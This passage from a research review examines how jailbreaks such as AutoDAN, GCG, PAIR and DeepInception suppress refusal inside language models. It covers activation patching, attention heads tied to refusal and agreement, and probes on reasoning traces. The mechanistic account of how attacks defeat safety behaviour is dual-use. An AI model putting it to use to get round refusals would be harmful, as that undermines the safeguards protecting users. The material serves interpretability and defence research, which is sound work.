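divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q), over all tokens.

Suppose the original request gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1, while the jailbreak gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or 1.15. If a change to the hidden states raises "I" to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The list of changes that closes the gap is the explanation, and the probabilities are again what it explains.

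Each change affects one token position and one concept from a sparse autoencoder. LOCA copies the strength of that concept from the original request and leaves everything else alone:

new h = h − (v · h)v + (v · h₀)v,

where h is the jailbreak's hidden state, h₀ is the matching one from the original request, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 1), h₀ is (1, 5) and v is (0, 1), the new state is (3, 5). LOCA estimates the effect of every possible change from gradients, makes the best one, recalculates and repeats. In a check on 28,000 changes, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81.

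| Model | Where refusal returned | Average changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Around layer 10 | 12 |

Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most of LOCA's changes were at positions within the user's request. In the middle layers, more of them were at punctuation and the markers the chat format adds after the request.

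LOCA meets the causal test, which attribution and decoding don't, because changing the proposed cause changes the output. It is less certain that its explanations make sense to a reader. Kumar and Ahuja examined one AutoDAN jailbreak in detail. At layer 11, they restored refusal with two changes, strengthening a concept that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for code. They infer that the jailbreak hid the harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes to concepts associated with generic text, website notices, chemical companies and harmless questions. The last change strengthened the harmless-question concept, which should have made a refusal less likely. They suspect that they misread the concept.

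The refused request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so LOCA needs a rule for pairing each jailbreak token with a token from the refused request. Pairing them at random worked about as well as pairing them in order or by similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the refused request carry similar safety information. If so, the jailbreak word that an explanation identifies may be meaningful, but the word in the refused request that supplied its new value is largely interchangeable with the others.

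LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the model's most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. In 102 of 1,018 Llama pairs, the original and jailbroken replies already began with the same word. Some jailbroken replies open with "I cannot" and then comply. In such cases the divergence is small from the start, so there is almost nothing for LOCA to explain. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also checked complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

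### Components that favour "Sorry"

A model calculates its logits by adding up contributions from many attention heads and other components. He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, combine probes with a count of these contributions, using five Llama and Vicuna models and seven kinds of jailbreak. They train probes to separate harmful from safe prompts, then pass the probe's direction through the output layer to see which tokens it favours. For Llama 2 7B, the tokens at the two ends are "Sure" and "Sorry". Each component then gets a score:

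refusal score = logit it adds to "Sorry" − logit it adds to "Sure".

In the toy model from the first section, a component that adds (−0.5, 0.5) to the hidden state raises the logit of "Sorry" by 1 and leaves "Sure" unchanged, so its score is 1. The score measures only direct contributions to the logits. A component in an early layer could trigger a refusal by influencing later components and still score close to zero, which may be why the high scores were mainly in later layers.

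By the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the probes classified nearly 99% of test prompts correctly. He and colleagues caution, as Liu and colleagues did for Sentinel's probes, that the model may not use the separation the probes detect when it refuses. The most accurate probe was the hardest to interpret. Its direction favoured "Yes" at one end but otherwise mostly unrelated fragments, while two slightly less accurate probes gave clear sets of words such as "Sure" and "cannot".

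A direction that decodes into clear words can still mislead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same reading to a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. The probe had learnt to recognise the word the model was about to write, rather than to measure whether the model can identify gaps in its own knowledge. Its ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and the next was "there". Nearly all of the model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and "there" is the second most common opening.

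In Llama 2 7B, one attention head contributed most to refusal and another contributed most to agreement. The table shows their activity under four jailbreaks, scaled so that the refusal head's activity is 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's is 1 on safe requests.

| Prompts | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
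| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement to different degrees. On this model, however, GCG and PAIR barely affected the refusal head, and AutoDAN barely affected the agreement head. These figures fit better with Tan and colleagues' remark that similar behaviour can have distinct internal causes. If all these attacks produced the same probability of "Sure", that probability could not be used to tell them apart.

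Jailbreaks that made the probe more likely to classify a prompt as safe also tended to shift these components towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because the probe's direction selects the tokens that define the refusal scores. JailbreakScope also measures the components without changing them. To show that the two heads cause refusal and agreement, someone would have to alter their activity and see whether the reply changes.

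Its token-by-token measurements show changes during the reply that a first-token explanation misses. When a jailbroken model apologised first and complied later, the refusal head was active at the start of the reply and then faded. An explanation of the word "Sorry" would correctly account for the initial refusal but not show that the model later complied.

### Uses that don't depend on a reason

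Many safety tasks don't require knowing the model's reasons. An operator who sets a blocking threshold needs scores that separate harmful from harmless requests at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and can measure directly whether they do. In *SDialog*, the probability of "I" works as a sign of refusal, whatever Llama-3's reasons for refusing, because the model's opening words vary much more on harmless requests, where the most likely one, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26.

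An auditor can use the same kind of reading to compare versions of a model. If an update lowers the average probability of "I can't" on a fixed set of fraud requests from 0.7 to 0.4, the auditor knows that the model's behaviour has changed and which replies to inspect. An engineer can also sort false alarms by the words that attribution ranks highest, then rewrite some of the prompts without those words. The attributions only have to suggest useful edits, because running the classifier on the edited prompts tests whether the words contributed to the false alarms.

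Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose information. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. For example, if a method passed erasure tests on short questions about software but failed them on long role-play prompts, an engineer could rely on it only for the software questions.

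The standard has to be higher when people act on the reason itself. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Similarly, a chatbot's operator might tell a customer that a privacy rule blocked a request, or rewrite that rule because too many customers complained. If danger or legal risk caused the refusals, rewriting the rule won't stop them. The operator can check this beforehand by removing the rule from a test copy of the service and measuring the probability of "I can't" again.

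## Models that reason before they answer

Before they answer, reasoning models write out their working in a trace that can run to thousands of tokens. Special markers separate the trace from the answer. An ordinary chat model's first token begins a refusal or a compliant answer, but a reasoning model's first token only begins the trace. In the DeepSeek models that *First Token Matters* studies, that token is usually "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refuses. Nearly all the evidence on reasoning models comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

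The same paper traces the preference for "Okay" over "Sorry" to the words of the prompt. Formatting tokens and instruction words such as "Write" influenced it much more than harmful words did, so "Okay" shows little more than that the user asked for something. On average, the most influential instruction word or formatting token scored 3.3 times as high as the most influential harmful word when the model eventually refused, and 3.5 times as high when it gave a harmful answer.

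The answer has a first token too, and words such as "Sorry" are informative there, but by then the trace may have settled the outcome. At the end of the prompt, the probability of a refusal is an average over all the traces the model might write:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(refusal | prompt, trace).

The probabilities at the start of the answer are conditional on the one trace the model wrote. Suppose half the possible traces lead to a refusal 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The probability of refusal is 0.5 before the trace begins, but it will be about 0.98 or 0.02 when measured at the start of the answer.

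### What the first hidden state predicts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a refusal can be predicted when the reasoning trace has barely begun. They ran four models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which looked harmful, and used four guard models to label each answer as a refusal or not. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the trace and, for comparison, a classifier whose only input was the token the model had written. The table shows the AUC for predicting a refusal.

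| Model | Hidden state | Text of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

These figures pool harmful and harmless prompts, so a probe that partly detects harm would score higher. The paper also gives a range of 0.840 to 0.948, probably for the two kinds of prompt separately. If so, the probe can also predict which harmful requests the model will refuse.

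The text predicts poorly because it hardly varies. The result for Olmo was exactly 0.500 with no uncertainty, which suggests that all its traces opened with the same token, and a token that never changes can't predict anything.

The classifier in this comparison saw one sampled token and not the distribution behind it, so the result doesn't show that the output probabilities are uninformative. Suppose "Okay" has a probability of 0.98 after two requests, while "Sorry" has 0.0001 after one and 0.01 after the other. The model will nearly always write "Okay" after both, but the log-odds of "Sorry" are −9.2 and −4.6. The last hidden state is one linear step from the logits, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes for the end of the prompt, so a regression on the full set of logits might do about as well as the probe. Ri and colleagues did not test such a regression,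 but they found that probes on the prompt were weak at most positions and improved sharply near its end, where the model computes the first token's probabilities.

A top-20 list is much less promising, because refusal words may not be on it and the useful evidence could be spread over thousands of other unlikely tokens.

### Regenerating the reply from points in the trace

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi measured how much a model's compliance depends on its reasoning trace (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2026 version). They generated five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

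| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the reduction would occur even if the trace had no influence. If one of a prompt's 25 answers complies by chance and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the standard deviation across all 25 is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace containing that answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08.

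Individual prompts give better evidence. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model produced five traces, with ten answers from each. All ten answers scored 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two.

To find the sentences responsible, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts like this one, where the outcome depended heavily on the trace, and cut the traces after each sentence. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. The spread of scores fell sharply near the start on the DeepSeek Llama model, often after a single sentence, but gradually on GPT-OSS-20B. With only ten completions, a refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a small shift between neighbouring sentences may be chance.

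The researchers tested opening sentences directly by supplying one and having the DeepSeek Llama model generate 15 continuations. They repeated this with the DeepSeek Qwen model, which was trained on traces from the same teacher model. The table shows the average compliance scores.

| Part of the opening sentence | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
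| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the published examples, openings that describe someone making a request mostly led to refusals, while those that treat the task as the model's own mostly led to compliance. All of the openings begin with "Okay" or "Alright" and differ a few tokens later, where the model might write "I'm" or "the user". The probabilities of those words after "Okay, so" might predict a refusal better than the probability of "Sorry" does, at least in models trained on DeepSeek's traces. None of these studies tested this.

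### Early prediction and the influence of the trace

An early signal can predict refusal even if the reasoning trace influences the outcome. The AUC is calculated across different prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different traces for the same prompt. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts, always answers another 30, and refuses the remaining 40 half the time, depending on which trace it writes. A probe that scored each prompt by its chance of refusal, without using the trace, would have an AUC of 0.92. The trace could therefore decide many cases despite the high AUCs that Ri and colleagues report.

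Their own comparison of answers with and without thinking supports this. Thinking changed the majority outcome on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. It tended to make three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, on both harmful and harmless requests.

The two papers do differ on how long the outcome stays open. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length, drew eight answers at each cut and calculated

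variation = 4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of refusals. The variation is 0 when all eight answers agree and 0.44 when one differs. The average was already below 0.2 at the first cut, and they conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. But this measure only shows that answers from the same cut agree with each other. If all eight answers were refusals at 20% and all eight were harmful at 80%, the variation would be 0 both times.

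The two teams also seem to have continued from the cuts differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, which estimates the chance of refusal the way ProbGuard's training targets estimate risk. Ri and colleagues apparently closed the trace and had the model answer at once, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls forced answer completion. A forced answer shows what the model would do if it stopped reasoning there. A model that has only restated a request might refuse when forced to answer, yet comply after more reasoning.

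The choice of prompts probably explains much of the remaining difference. The gradual change on GPT-OSS-20B comes from prompts selected because the trace mattered. On most prompts, that model's answers hardly varied.

Ri and colleagues also found that much apparent deliberation has no detectable effect on the answer. They used three large language models to label each sentence of the reasoning traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. They then drew 100 answers before and after each switch, and 71 to 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference. With samples of this size, a change from 50% to 60% refusals would not be significant, so some of those switches may have had a modest effect. But about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed,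 so a reader of the trace would wrongly think the outcome was still open.

The early hidden state may influence what follows. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call an outside tool, in some cases before they had written any reasoning. Moving the hidden states along the direction linked to that decision reversed it in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new decision. In refusals, the early state could similarly make some traces more likely, and the trace could then determine whether the model refuses.

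Replacing the first token of a reasoning trace can change the answer even when the original token predicts nothing. *First Token Matters* reports that starting the trace with "Safety" reduced the share of harmful answers on one test from 37.4% to 4.5% for the DeepSeek Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the Qwen model.

### A refusal score that falls before the answer

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it at every token of the prompt and trace. On harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose and then stayed high through most of the trace. In models with weak safety training, the score fell sharply over the last few tokens, which include the marker that closes the trace. Models with better safety training showed little or no fall, and in some of them the score rose.

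Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models are on course to refuse until something suppresses the refusal just before the answer. They identified attention heads that lower the score, and disabling 3% of them brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is good evidence that those heads affect the outcome. Cutting the reasoning trace short also made the score fall less and refusals more common.

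The high score in the middle of the trace is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so it may detect harm, refusal or both. It was also trained only on the last position before the answer. At earlier positions, a high score may only mean that the model is writing about something harmful. Doda's probes, also trained only on final tokens, gave high scores at earlier positions even on harmless prompts.

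The fall could then mean that the probe switches from measuring harm during the trace to measuring refusal at its end. Zhao and colleagues found a similar switch in ordinary chat models, where the hidden states at the end of the user's request mainly reflect harm, and those after the markers that follow it mainly reflect refusal.

Another result from Ri and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared the last layer's hidden states in replies that ended in refusal with those in replies that ended in compliance, at 100 points along the trace:

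J = squared distance between the two groups' averages / total variance within the groups.

J was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end, so refusal and compliance are hardest to tell apart in the middle. This may be because the last layer mostly prepares the next word, and traces differ most in wording in the middle. A score that stays high in the middle whether the model goes on to refuse or comply looks more like a measure of harm than of an intention to refuse.

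*First Token Matters* reports a similar drop at the first token of the trace. A measure of refusal falls there after harmful requests, but in the DeepSeek Llama model it also falls after harmless ones. Some of the drop may simply reflect the change from reading a prompt to writing a trace.

The fall at the end can help in choosing training data even if its meaning is unclear. Yin and colleagues picked the 700 of about 40,000 training examples that had the largest falls. Training on those alone cut the DeepSeek Llama model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set.

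### Positions worth reading

Predictions of whether an answer will be safe improve as more of the reasoning trace is used. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) trained probes on hidden states from the ends of sentences, using only harmful requests. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for predicting a safe answer rose from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The probes were trained on complete traces, so the low starting score may understate how well safety can be predicted early on. Several classifiers applied to the text of the trace scored only about 50, partly because traces that sounded safe often led to unsafe answers.

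| Position | What to read | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt or first token of the trace | A probe or the full set of logits | How likely the prompt is to end in refusal, across the traces the model might write |
| End of the first sentence | Regenerated replies or a probe trained at that point | How the model's framing of the request has changed that chance |
| Middle of the trace | A forced answer | What the model would do if it stopped there |
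| First token of the answer | Probabilities of refusal words | Whether this answer is likely to open with a refusal |

Regenerating replies is too slow for live traffic, since ten replies from each sentence of a 40-sentence trace would take 400 completions. An operator could instead generate the replies in advance and use them to train a probe or guard, as ProbGuard did for the openings of ordinary replies.

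The simplest change for an operator who already uses refusal tokens is to read them at the start of the answer. A probe reading taken a few tokens earlier, before the closing marker, could show a strong tendency to refuse even when the model is about to comply. However, waiting for the answer means the model must generate the whole trace first. If users can see the trace, a block may then come too late, because the trace often contains harmful content.
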